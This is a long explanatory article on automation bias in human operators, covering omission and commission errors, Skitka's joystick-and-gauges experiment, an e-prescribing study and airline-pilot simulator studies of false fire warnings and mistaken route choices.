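# Why operators follow automated cues and overlook displays that contradict them

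## What an automated cue is and what checking it involves

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated system to rely on its messages instead of checking the evidence themselves. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied airline cockpits, gave the term its standard definition in 1996. Researchers have since looked for the same tendency in medicine, law and public administration, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of work with AI systems. The automated systems in question, called aids, monitor, diagnose or recommend while a person remains responsible for the decision. Most aids are right most of the time, and people usually work better with one than without. Errors arise when the aid is wrong or silent and the person does not consult a gauge or document within reach that would have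 shown the problem.

A cockpit screen might flash a warning that the number 1 engine is on fire and an instruction to shut it down, while the gauges for that engine read normal. In this example, the flight computer is the aid and the flashing message is an automated cue. An automated cue is any output of the aid that a person takes as information about the situation. Silence can also be a cue, since a pilot who sees no fire warning normally concludes that there is no fire. The gauges are the instruments, a term that covers anything a person can check the aid against, such as a map, a raw reading or the source document behind a summary.

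A pilot who shuts down the healthy engine makes a commission error, which means following a wrong message from the aid although other available information contradicts it. If the engine is burning and the gauges show it but no message appears, a pilot who therefore does nothing makes an omission error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes giving students a harder version of the case. They were to imagine a bang, a smell of smoke, a computer message about a fire in engine 1, and gauges showing engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. She modelled this scenario on an event that Mosier, Palmer and Degani had used in a full flight simulation in 1992.

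### From cue to action

Skitka's definition of a commission error covers two different lapses. A pilot may act on the message without verifying it, or may read the gauges and follow the message anyway. Either way, the pilot switches off the same engine, so an investigator cannot identify the lapse from the outcome alone and has to break the episode into steps.

1. The cue arrives, or fails to. A flashing message has more salience than a needle resting in its normal range: it draws the eye whatever its reliability. A missing message is harder on the operator in one respect, because nothing marks the moment at which a check would pay off.
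2. The operator decides whether to look further. "Decides" may be too strong a word for someone whose hand is already on the switch. Not looking is the plainest failure in the sequence, although with a good aid and a heavy workload it can also be the sensible choice.
3. The operator finds the right reading. In the engine case this takes one glance. In other jobs the relevant evidence lies across several screens, and someone who consults only part of it may come away reassured. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, report that undue trust becomes more likely as verification becomes more complex.
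4. The operator takes the reading in. It is possible to rest one's eyes on a gauge and not register what it shows. This is looking without seeing, and a person who has done it may sincerely believe that the check took place.
5. The operator weighs the reading against the cue. Someone who registers the normal gauge and gives it too little weight, perhaps on the theory that its sensor has burned through, is discounting it. Setting a gauge aside is no error in itself, since gauges fail as well. It becomes one when the gauge deserved more belief than it got.
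6. The operator acts. A correct judgment can still come too late or end in the wrong button.

Skitka noted that in her earlier experiments, the aid's messages always called for an action, while the instruments generally indicated that the operator should do nothing or do something else. An operator who preferred to act would therefore have responded the same way as one who trusted computers too much.

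Omission errors belong mostly to the early steps, and Skitka regarded them as lapses of vigilance in which people leave the monitoring to the machine. She left open whether people make commission errors because they fail to check or because they check and discount what they find. The answer matters for preventing the error, because an instruction to look at the gauges can do little for a pilot who has already looked.

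### The definition and the proposed causes

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the term for the omission and commission errors that result from using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and usually gives a good enough answer. "Seeking" means looking for the right reading, and "processing" means taking it in and weighing it. The definition covers both steps and doesn't specify at which one the operator fails.

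People use the term "automation bias" in two ways. In the 1998 wording, it means the errors themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on decision software in hiring, quotes a version by Mosier and colleagues in which it means the tendency that leads to them. The second definition seems more useful, because a pilot who never looks past the message has the same habit when the message is correct and there is no error to reveal it.

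Mosier, Skitka and later writers have proposed three causes. The most familiar is that following a cue saves effort. People tend to put as little mental work into a judgment as they can get away with (psychologists speak of the "cognitive miser"), and reading a message takes less effort than finding and interpreting the data behind it. The second is that operators believe the machine is more capable than they are. If the computer measures more finely and calculates faster than a person, its message can look more like a fact than like one source among several. The third is that operators share responsibility with the machine. People often put less work into a shared task than into one they do alone (social loafing), and an operator may treat the aid as a colleague who has taken over the monitoring.

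These explanations are compatible, but they predict different results. If effort is the main cause, errors should become rarer when checking is quick and the operator has little else to do. If the cause is a belief that the machine is superior, quick checks will help less, because the operator will still side with the computer after seeing the gauge. If responsibility is the cause, holding operators accountable for the result should change their behaviour even when the display stays the same.

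Skitka's questionnaires offer some support for the second and third explanations. Participants who made more errors agreed more strongly that the aid made their responses more accurate and that it let them off-load responsibility for the monitoring. This is weak evidence of cause, because participants filled in the questionnaire after the session, and people who had relied on the aid might well describe it that way. The same data count slightly against the effort explanation, since people with and without an aid rated the task equally difficult and reported trying equally hard. But the effort questions asked about improving one's speed and tracking, not about checking the aid, so people may still have put less effort into checking.

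### Complacency and justified reliance

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its chance of failing warrants. Unlike automation bias, which concerns what an operator does with a cue, it describes how the operator monitors the system over time. An operator who has not glanced at a failure-prone system for an hour has been complacent even if nothing went wrong.

The distinction between complacency and automation bias is less clear in the literature. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, review the experiments and conclude that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They argue that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by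 how the aid fails. After participants in a simulated process-control task had got used to a perfect aid, one group received wrong advice and another received none. The researchers attribute the first group's errors to automation bias and the second group's to complacency. They found that wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than the loss of advice did.

That finding is a good reason to keep the two failures of the aid separate, but researchers label them inconsistently. When someone misses a fault because the aid gave no warning, Wickens and colleagues call it complacency, while Mosier and Skitka call it automation bias. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. "Omission error" and "commission error" are safer terms because they describe what the person did without assuming why.

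Relying on an aid is not in itself automation bias or complacency. An operator who tried to verify every message would have no time for the rest of the job. Romeo and Conti describe appropriate reliance as relying on automation when its information is accurate and not relying on it when it isn't. That standard works for grading results, but an operator can't apply it when deciding whether to rely on a message, because they don't yet know whether the message is accurate. They can know roughly how often the aid errs, how serious a mistake would be and how much work a check would take. Whether reliance is justified depends on these factors, so a justified decision not to check will sometimes turn out badly.

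In slides for the National Academies, the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens distinguishes trust in automation, a subjective attitude, from dependence on it, which is observable behaviour, and notes that the two are often weakly correlated. An operator who says they doubt the aid may still do whatever it recommends. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check it.

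### Three kinds of conflict

In the engine-fire case, the instruments contradict an aid that the operator believes. The gauge reading is disconfirming evidence, meaning information that counts against what the aid indicates or what the operator thinks. If the operator misses or dismisses this evidence and follows the aid, the result is a commission error.

A different conflict arises when the automation does something the operator did not expect, such as when an autopilot flies through the altitude at which the crew thought it would level off. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call such episodes automation surprises. They begin with a mismatch between what the crew believe the system is set up to do and what it is doing. A mistaken input can cause the mismatch, as can a mode change that the system makes by itself. Woods and Sarter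 found the potential for surprise greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour.

Crews in these episodes generally notice their mistake when the aircraft behaves strangely, rather than from the displays that show the state of the automation, and this may leave little time to recover. The automation may be working exactly as its designers intended. The crew's mistake is to misunderstand what the automation is doing, rather than to trust it too much.

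The aid can also contradict what the operator already believes, as when a program suggests a different diagnosis from the one a doctor is sure of. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information so that it fits existing beliefs, makes the doctor less likely to accept that suggestion, but it can also make them more likely to accept one that matches their diagnosis. Romeo and Conti, citing work by Lu and Yin, note that users may over-rely on a model when its output matches their beliefs and under-rely on it when its output would correct them. They treat algorithm aversion, the general reluctance to accept what an algorithm recommends, as the counterpart of automation bias.

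In these conflicts, people can give the aid too much weight, like the pilot who shuts down a healthy engine, or too little, like the doctor who dismisses a correct suggestion. A general warning to be more sceptical of computers might prevent the pilot's error but would probably make the doctor's more likely.

### What a part-task experiment can show

Much of the evidence on omission and commission errors comes from part-task experiments, which reproduce only a few components of a job. In Skitka's experiment, students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Gideon and Boring explain in a paper on types of simulator that every simulator represents some elements of the real system, controls them, and omits others. A part-task experiment omits a great deal to gain more control over what remains.

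Controlled experiments can identify causes because the experimenter can present identical events to people with and without an aid. If those with the aid miss more events, the difficulty of the events cannot be the reason. The experimenter also knows the right answer. Operators in real control rooms can rarely be sure which source is correct, but Skitka told her participants that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not, so the correct response was to follow the instruments whenever the two disagreed.

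Such an experiment cannot show how often the error occurs at work, because the experimenter decides how many times the aid will fail, and the participants are often students with minutes of practice and nothing at stake. Whether students can stand in for professionals depends on the question. *Novices as models of expert operators*, from a test facility of the US nuclear regulator, concludes that students can help identify safety concerns related to workload. This does not establish that they would follow a false alarm as often as licensed operators do.

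Researchers disagree about how the degree of automation (how much of the work the machine does) affects crews in nuclear control rooms. Experiments, many of them on simple tasks, had suggested that more automation improves routine performance but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this on licensed crews in a full-scope power-plant simulator. The expected drop in performance did not appear, and the crews' awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that a valve in the plant seemed to have failed in that study, while the automated aid kept working. They also objected to the measure of awareness and suspected that there were too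 few crews to detect a difference.

The point about the valve is strong, because studying crews whose aid always works cannot show what happens when an aid misleads them. But it only defends the earlier result and does not show that the result applies to real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues concede that their pooled analysis of 18 studies lacked real operators in complex settings, and they call the application to such work an open issue.

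## The part-task experiment: the same events with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and NASA researcher Mark Burdick ran the joystick-and-gauges experiment with 80 students. Half had an aid that sometimes failed, and the rest had none. Skitka described the experiment in her final report to NASA, and the three published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* According to Aviation Today, it was the first study to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

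### The task

Each student sat alone in a cubicle in front of a screen divided into quarters. In the top right, a target circle drifted, and the student used a joystick to keep it centred on a symbol for the aircraft. This task was continuous and demanded the most attention. In the lower right, a pink square moved slowly across a map. Whenever it reached a red or blue triangle, the student pressed the matching button to simulate radioing a position to a control tower. The lower left held four gauges. If one entered a red zone, the student pressed the button for that gauge. If three did so together, the student pressed a reset button instead. A gauge that got no response returned to normal after ten seconds, so to catch every event without help, the student had to check the gauges at least that often.

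The students practised for ten minutes with feedback and then flew eight trials, which lasted about 67 minutes in total and included 100 events: 56 single gauges, 22 triple gauges and 22 triangles.

For half the students, the top left quarter of the screen showed messages from an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid gave correct messages for 88 events, failed to announce six others, and six times gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka spread both kinds of failure evenly over the three types of event. When she asked these students afterwards, all of them remembered that the instruments were always accurate, but three said the aid was completely reliable too, despite her warning. The other half had no aid and heard nothing about one.

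Skitka scored the silent events leniently. She counted a miss only when a student did not respond at all, so pressing the wrong button still counted as noticing the event. When the aid gave a wrong directive, she counted an error if the student followed it.

### More errors, and a better score

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%). Of the 39 aided students in the analysis, one followed none of the wrong directives and 23 followed at least four, including nine who followed all six.

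But the aided students gave more correct responses over the whole session, 88.67 against 83.68 for the unaided students. The table splits both scores by what the aid did.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +0.13 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −0.38 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.01 | −0.65 |
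| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +0.05 |

The figures in the aided column add up exactly: 83.03 + 3.56 + 2.08 = 88.67. For the unaided column, Skitka gives the first figure, the total and the 0.18 misses, and the 6.01 comes from subtraction. Allowing for rounding, 6.01 is a perfect score on the six events with wrong directives. Students without an aid never received those directives, so they could hardly go wrong on these events, and Skitka appears to have credited them with a correct response each time.

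Skitka remarks that people performed at almost exactly the reliability of the aid, which was right 88% of the time, but the match is a coincidence. A student who obeyed every message and never looked at an instrument would have scored 88. The real students failed on about five of the events that the aid announced correctly, and responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve on which it failed. They could have scored 100 by checking the instruments at every message and watching the gauges in between.

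So the aided students followed the aid's bad advice and also left some of its good advice unused. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a more extreme case of good advice going unused. Participants had to detect a signal with and without a fairly accurate aid, which also indicated the certainty of its judgments. With the aid, they performed little better than predicted by the least efficient ways of combining their own judgments with the aid's.

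The account in Aviation Today gives the three error rates but omits the total scores. Someone who read only that account would conclude that the students did better without the aid, but they did so only on the twelve failures, not over the whole session.

### What the unaided group establishes

The unaided students used the same joystick and gauges and missed almost none of the same six events. Task difficulty therefore accounts for about 3 of the 41 percentage points, and the aid accounts for the rest.

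That leaves open how the aid caused the misses. Skitka's explanation is that students handed the monitoring over to it. The aid may also have made unannounced events too rare to watch for easily. Students without the aid had to spot an event about every 40 seconds, while those with it had to spot only six in 67 minutes, or one every eleven minutes, and people find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. This second explanation could apply even to a conscientious student who had handed over nothing.

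Commission errors have no such control group, because a student without an aid cannot obey its wrong directive. Skitka therefore offered the 3.92 only as a baseline. It shows that people often follow a wrong message when an accurate gauge on the same screen contradicts it, but not that they do so because the message comes from a machine. They might have obeyed a colleague just as readily, or pressed a button because they had got used to pressing buttons during an hour of the task. Separating these possibilities requires presenting the same message from different sources, which Skitka tried later in her scenario studies.

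In the discussion section of her NASA report, Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on the six silent events as 65%. It should be 59%, because 2.44 misses leave 3.56 correct responses out of six. The aided students followed wrong directives about 65% of the time, so the two results were probably mixed up. The 1999 paper seems to have the right figure, since Aviation Today drew on it and reports an error rate of 41% for these events. The catalogue abstract of Skitka's report repeats the 65%, and anyone who quotes it will understate how much the aid impaired detection.

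The significance test for the same comparison contains a smaller error. Its degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size, imply 64 students, but the test value is correct only for 79, the number in the other comparisons. The degrees of freedom are therefore probably a misprint, and no large group of students is missing from the result.

### When the aid stops paying

The aid in this experiment failed on 12% of events but still raised the score by five points. We can use the table to estimate how many failures would have eliminated the benefit.

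The students gained (83.03 − 71.85) / 88, or about 0.13 of a correct response, for each event that the aid announced correctly. They lost (5.82 − 3.56) / 6, or 0.38, for each event that it failed to announce, and (6.01 − 2.08) / 6, or 0.65, for each wrong directive. One wrong directive thus cancelled the benefit of about five correct announcements, and one missed announcement cancelled the benefit of about three.

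Suppose that the aid fails on a share *f* of all events, and that half of these failures are silences and half are wrong directives. The average failure then costs 0.516 of a response. The benefit disappears when the gains equal the losses:

(1 − *f*) × 0.127 = *f* × 0.516

This gives *f* = 0.127 / 0.643, or about 0.20. An aid that failed on more than about 20% of the events would have left these students worse off than no aid. The limit would be about 25% if the aid failed only by staying silent, and about 16% if it failed only by giving wrong directives.

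The calculation assumes that people keep behaving the same way as failures become more common, which they probably would not. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises earlier findings that people depend on an aid less as it gets less reliable, but may still depend on it below a reliability of about 75%, where they would do better to ignore it. That threshold is close to the 80% derived here, though the agreement may be partly luck because the tasks and measures differ. The pattern suggests that people reduce their dependence, but not enough. If Skitka's students had adjusted, their aid would have remained useful at failure rates somewhat above 20%.

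The lenient scoring of silent events seems to have little effect on the break-even point. Students without an aid could not tell the six silent events from the other 88, so they should have done equally well on both, but they scored 97% on the six and 82% on the 88. Most of this gap probably comes from the scoring, since a wrong button counted as a success on the six and as a failure on the 88. Stricter scoring would lower both groups' results on the silent events. If the same share of responses was wrong in each group, the difference between the groups on these events falls from 0.38 to 0.32, and the break-even point moves only from 20% to 21%.

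The estimate of how much a wrong directive harmed performance is less certain, because it depends on the full marks that the unaided students received for events where nothing had prompted them to act.

The benefit of an aid depends on the task. Students already handled 82% of ordinary events without the aid, so it could add little. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an experiment in which people classified shapes with and without automated cues, the cues improved efficiency more when the task was difficult. The advantage was less apparent when the researchers mixed reliable, unreliable and absent cues at random. An aid for a harder task could therefore fail more often than the one in Skitka's experiment and still be worth having, if people know which aid they are using.

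This calculation treats all events as equal, so missing a triangle on a map counts as much as missing an engine fire. In an aircraft, three correctly announced triangles would not make up for a missed fire. For real equipment, the calculation has to weight each error by its consequences, and the break-even point may then be far below 20%.

### What the students believed about the aid

After the session, the students rated several statements about the task and estimated how often the aid had failed. Skitka correlated these answers with the students' errors. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, while 1 or −1 means that they move together perfectly, in the same direction for 1 and in opposite directions for −1.

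| Belief or estimate | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid made my responses more accurate | .44 | .59 |
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | .44 | .66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −.32 | −.28 |
| Estimated share of wrong directives | −.35 | −.44 |

The correlation of .66 is large for a questionnaire. Handing over responsibility and commission errors share about 44% of their variation. Students' reported effort was almost unrelated to these errors (.05). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar link in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed suggested annotations. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions that carried an AI label.

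The two negative rows show that students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka reverses this result when she writes that participants who felt the aid was most reliable were the least likely to make errors. She calls the results "somewhat contradictory" because the same errors went with a belief that the aid improved accuracy. She seems to have read a high estimate of failures as a high estimate of reliability. Correcting the sign removes the contradiction, since students who thought well of the aid followed it more and missed more.

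These correlations don't show that a low opinion of the aid protected students from errors. A student who checked the gauges would notice more of the aid's wrong directives, so she would both make fewer errors and report that the aid was less reliable. The two correlations with missed events are also too weak to be statistically significant in a group of 39.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, and about 94% of its directives were right, but the students put both figures at roughly 82%. By their estimates, the aid would fail on about a third of events, well past the break-even point, yet they had obeyed most of its wrong directives.

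Complacency is an awkward name for this because it suggests contentment with the machine. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) found a similar combination among clinicians who read mammograms with computer prompts. The prompts affected the clinicians' decisions even though the clinicians reported mistrusting the tool. The paper also cites a suggestion by Wickens and Dixon that operators know an aid is unreliable but depend on it anyway to save attention for other tasks. Skitka's results give that idea little support. Her aided students tracked the target no better than the others, so if they saved any attention, they did not use it to improve their tracking.

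### Later tests of the result

No exact replication of the experiment seems to be on record. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an index of attempts to repeat published research, has no entry for the 1999 paper in *Studies published in the 1990s*. According to the atlas, a missing record means only that nobody has indexed an attempt. It does list one failed replication of a related classic, Muir and Moray's 1996 work on trust in automation. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated that work with a simulated pasteurising plant in *Revisiting human-machine trust*. Results from this period are therefore worth testing again.

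Skitka's second experiment on the same task compared crews and kinds of training. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives, somewhat fewer than in the first experiment. All of them had the aid, so the results add nothing to the comparison with unaided participants that made the first experiment informative.

The closest later test comes from medicine, and it includes the control for commission errors that Skitka's experiment lacked. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each list of medicines contained one that would harm the patient. In a third of the cases, the software flagged it. In another third, the software missed it and flagged a safe medicine instead. In the remaining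 third, there were no alerts. The students could consult a drug reference in every case. As in Skitka's experiment, they knew which source to believe, because the researchers told them to double-check every alert and to follow the reference if the two disagreed.

| Alerts | Harmful medicine prescribed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

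The first column repeats the omission result in a different profession, where people missed more with a failing aid than with no aid. The second column adds the new finding that students seldom withheld a safe medicine when nothing prompted them to, so the false alerts caused most of the commission errors. The rate of 64.3% is almost the same as Skitka's 65%, although tasks this different could easily have produced different rates. Lyell and colleagues did not vary who gave the warning, and a false warning from a pharmacist might have caused just as many errors.

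The two experiments differ most in how well people did without an aid. Skitka's unaided students missed 3% of the silent events, while the medical students without alerts overlooked about half of the harmful prescriptions, so alerts could help the medical students much more. The same break-even calculation, applied to the errors in this table, gives a limit of about one failure in three cases, where a failure means that the software both misses the harmful medicine and flags a safe one.

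Wickens and colleagues also had an unaided control group in their process-control experiment. Unlike Skitka's participants, theirs reported a lower workload with a correct aid. They were also slower to reach a diagnosis once the aid was gone.

Recent studies of AI advice tend to reproduce only the half of Skitka's design that tests how people respond to wrong directives. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. It reports automation bias at 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, far below Skitka's rate for wrong directives. Its control group made an identification without advice. No participant faced an event that the AI should have announced but did not, so the researchers could not measure omission errors.

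Skitka's students took part for course credit, and people with more at stake might check more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much less of it. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, and such workers earn more by hurrying. The medical students fit this explanation less well, because they were close to qualifying and were doing a task that junior doctors do every day, yet they still withheld a safe medicine after most false alerts. However, they knew that no real patient would take what they prescribed.

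## Pilots who acted on false warnings and wrong advice

In three simulator studies from the 1990s, many airline pilots shut down engines or chose routes on a computer's recommendation, even though the displays in front of them gave reasons not to. These pilots had trained for years to cross-check their instruments, so the studies show that professional training is not enough to prevent such errors. Some of the error rates are higher than those of Skitka's students, but the pilots faced different events, so the rates do not show that pilots are more prone to these errors.

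### A checklist that pointed to the wrong engine

Pilots use checklists so they don't have to rely on memory in an emergency. An electronic checklist can keep track of skipped items, and an auto-sensing one also detects which steps the crew has completed. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned that such systems may solve some problems and create others. They compared two kinds of electronic checklist with a paper one in a simulated emergency that called for an engine shutdown. They also compared crews who worked from memory with crews who worked from the list.

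In this emergency, the auto-sensing checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment shut that engine down, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

The paper-checklist group provides the comparison that Skitka's study lacked for commission errors. A quarter of these crews made the same mistake without the electronic recommendation, so the emergency must have been confusing in itself. The other 50 percentage points would be the effect of the electronic checklist, if the difference is real. That is uncertain because groups as small as four crews could produce figures of exactly 75% and 25%. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap this large in almost half of such experiments.

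Mosier and her co-authors concluded that crews gather less information when they read the state of a system from the checklist rather than from the system itself. They concluded the same about crews who performed the steps from memory, without a computer. A familiar routine may therefore discourage checking even when no machine supplies it.

### A complete route in place of a search

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how pilots reached their decisions as well as what they decided, whereas a wrong shutdown shows only the decision. They asked 30 airline pilots to think aloud while replanning flights around bad weather, and counted the routes the pilots worked out and the displays they opened. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

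The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning computer. Pilots with the first version could only sketch a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer calculated its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes. Pilots with the second version could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The third version had both tools, and as soon as the case began it also displayed a complete route chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

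The table gives the number of pilots out of ten for two of the four flights. On the first, from Portland to Northbrook, a line of thunderstorms blocked the original route. On the second, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, storms were scattered over a wide area.

| | Sketching only | Route on request | Route shown automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
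| Portland: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Cheyenne: worked out routes in different directions | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Cheyenne: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The Portland flight is direct evidence that a computer's recommendation can replace a pilot's own search for alternatives. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but none of the 20 who could get a complete route from the computer worked out a southern one for comparison. These 20 had the same weather data as the other 10 and looked at the radar about as often. It made little difference whether the computer offered the route unasked or the pilot requested it.

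According to Layton and colleagues, sketching a route affected the pilots' choice because they had to choose it one leg at a time. At one navigation point, they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north for longer. They zoomed in to see their options and saw that the earlier turn passed near the forecast storm. This prompted them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a route farther from the storm. Of the 20 pilots with a route-finding computer, 18 viewed the finished route on a map of the whole country, judged that it looked fine, and did not examine that turn.

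The computer's route was not a mistake in this case, and Layton and colleagues consider all the northern routes reasonable. Searching without the computer's help also had drawbacks. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten sketchers chose a southern route with headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never opened the wind display. Of the 20 pilots with a route-finding computer, 19 took the better northern route.

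On the Cheyenne flight, the computer's advice was poor because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Its eastern route ran between two severe storms that could have grown together. The computer suggested this route automatically to ten pilots, and four accepted it. Layton and colleagues write that the design induced 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. That overstates the effect, since one of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes also chose the eastern route, without any suggestion. With groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 30% of such experiments.

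These pilots did look for alternatives. Nine of the ten with the automatic suggestion worked out a route in another direction, more than in either of the other groups. The count probably overstates how thoroughly they searched, because they already had an eastern route on the screen and needed to add only one more, while pilots who sketched their routes had to draw both.

Several of the pilots worked out a western route, found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then fell back on the eastern route the computer had suggested, which they judged less strictly, without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One of these pilots said in the debriefing he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

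The pilots searched less on the flight where the advice was acceptable, but made the bad choices on the other flight, where most of those with automatic advice had considered an alternative. Less searching alone therefore doesn't explain the bad choices. A recommendation can apparently do harm in two ways, by ending the search early and by becoming the default when the search finds no perfect option. For this reason, Layton and colleagues reject "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation. They also found no apparent link between a pilot's performance and the amount or type of flying experience.

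### A fire that only one message announced

The 1998 cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues is closer to Skitka's experiment with students because it tested responses to both silent failures and false messages. The participants were pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, they flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400.

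The pilots' omission error rate was 55%, compared with 41% among Skitka's students. Unlike the student experiment, the pilot study had no group working without the automation, so it could not measure how many of the events the pilots would have missed without it.

The false engine-fire message appeared on the engine indication and crew alerting system, which collects warnings about the aircraft on one display. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indications of a fire were available. None of these accompanied the message, yet every pilot shut down the engine (Aviation Today writes "virtually all").

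In a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further indications it would be safer to leave the engine running. Ignorance therefore cannot explain the shutdowns, because the pilots knew that they should look for corroboration and where to find it, and the experimenters had just reminded them.

This figure is higher than the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed, but the two measure different things. The students' directives concerned routine events, while the pilots faced one alarming message about an emergency in which delay can be dangerous.

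The evidence against the message was also less noticeable than a contradicting gauge. The pilots had to notice that expected signs of a fire were missing, and a missing sign attracts little attention.

### Indications that had never appeared

When the pilots later described their decision, 67% recalled at least one supporting indication of the fire, although the simulator had shown none. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots used these recollections to justify the shutdown. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier et al., 2001) also reports false memories of this kind among professional crews.

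Mosier takes the memories as a sign that the pilots saw what they expected to see. On this view, the mistake happened during the flight, when a pilot who believed the message glanced at the engine displays and perceived the pattern that goes with a fire. Mosier suggests that experience can make this more likely, presumably because an experienced pilot has a firmer idea of what the displays should show.

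The mistake may instead have happened after the flight. A pilot who remembers shutting down an engine, and who thinks that a single message doesn't justify doing so, may infer that there were other signs and then mistake that inference for a memory. The pilots had also recently heard a list of five fire indications in the briefing, and may have confused one of them with something they saw in flight. Some may have remembered little and given the answer that made their decision look sound.

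The recollections fit all of these accounts because the pilots gave them only after landing. An eye-tracker could have shown whether the pilots looked at the engine displays. The experimenters could also have frozen the simulation just after the shutdown and asked for the readings, which would have left less time for the pilots to reconstruct their memories. A comparison with pilots who saw the same message but left the engine running would also have helped, but there were no such pilots. If they had recalled no extra indications, shutting down the engine would probably have been the source of the memories.

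If individual pilots recalled several false indications, they seem somewhat more likely to have reconstructed them afterwards than to have misread the displays during the flight. They would have had to misread several displays in the same direction, whereas one inference afterwards could produce all the false memories. This argument is weak, because a strong expectation could also have led them to misread every display.

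Misperception is unlikely to explain every shutdown. A third of the pilots shut down the engine but recalled no supporting indication. Unless they saw a false sign and then forgot it, they acted on the message alone. After a real incident, a pilot with a false memory may sincerely tell investigators that other indications confirmed the warning, when those indications were never there.

### Whether the shutdown was prudent

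One objection is that the pilots made no error. Crews learn to treat fire warnings as urgent, and an airliner can fly with one engine off. Ignoring a real warning could destroy the aircraft, while shutting down an engine because of a false one usually means a diversion and some embarrassment.

A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose that leaving a burning engine running is 20 times as bad as shutting down a healthy one, and let *p* be the probability that the fire is real. Shutting down is the better choice when

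20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. Even a warning that is usually false could justify a shutdown on these assumptions.

But this compares shutting down the engine only with leaving it running, and the pilots could also have checked the other indications first. If checking takes a few seconds, it does little harm when the fire is real and can prevent a needless shutdown when it is not. Shutting down the engine without checking would be prudent only if those seconds mattered or if the other indications were too unreliable to change the decision.

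The pilots' own statements also count against the objection. They said that without other indications, leaving the engine running would be safer, not that a fire message justifies a shutdown as a precaution. By that standard, all of them made a mistake. Their false memories are further evidence against the objection, because a pilot who thought the message was sufficient would not have needed to cite anything else.

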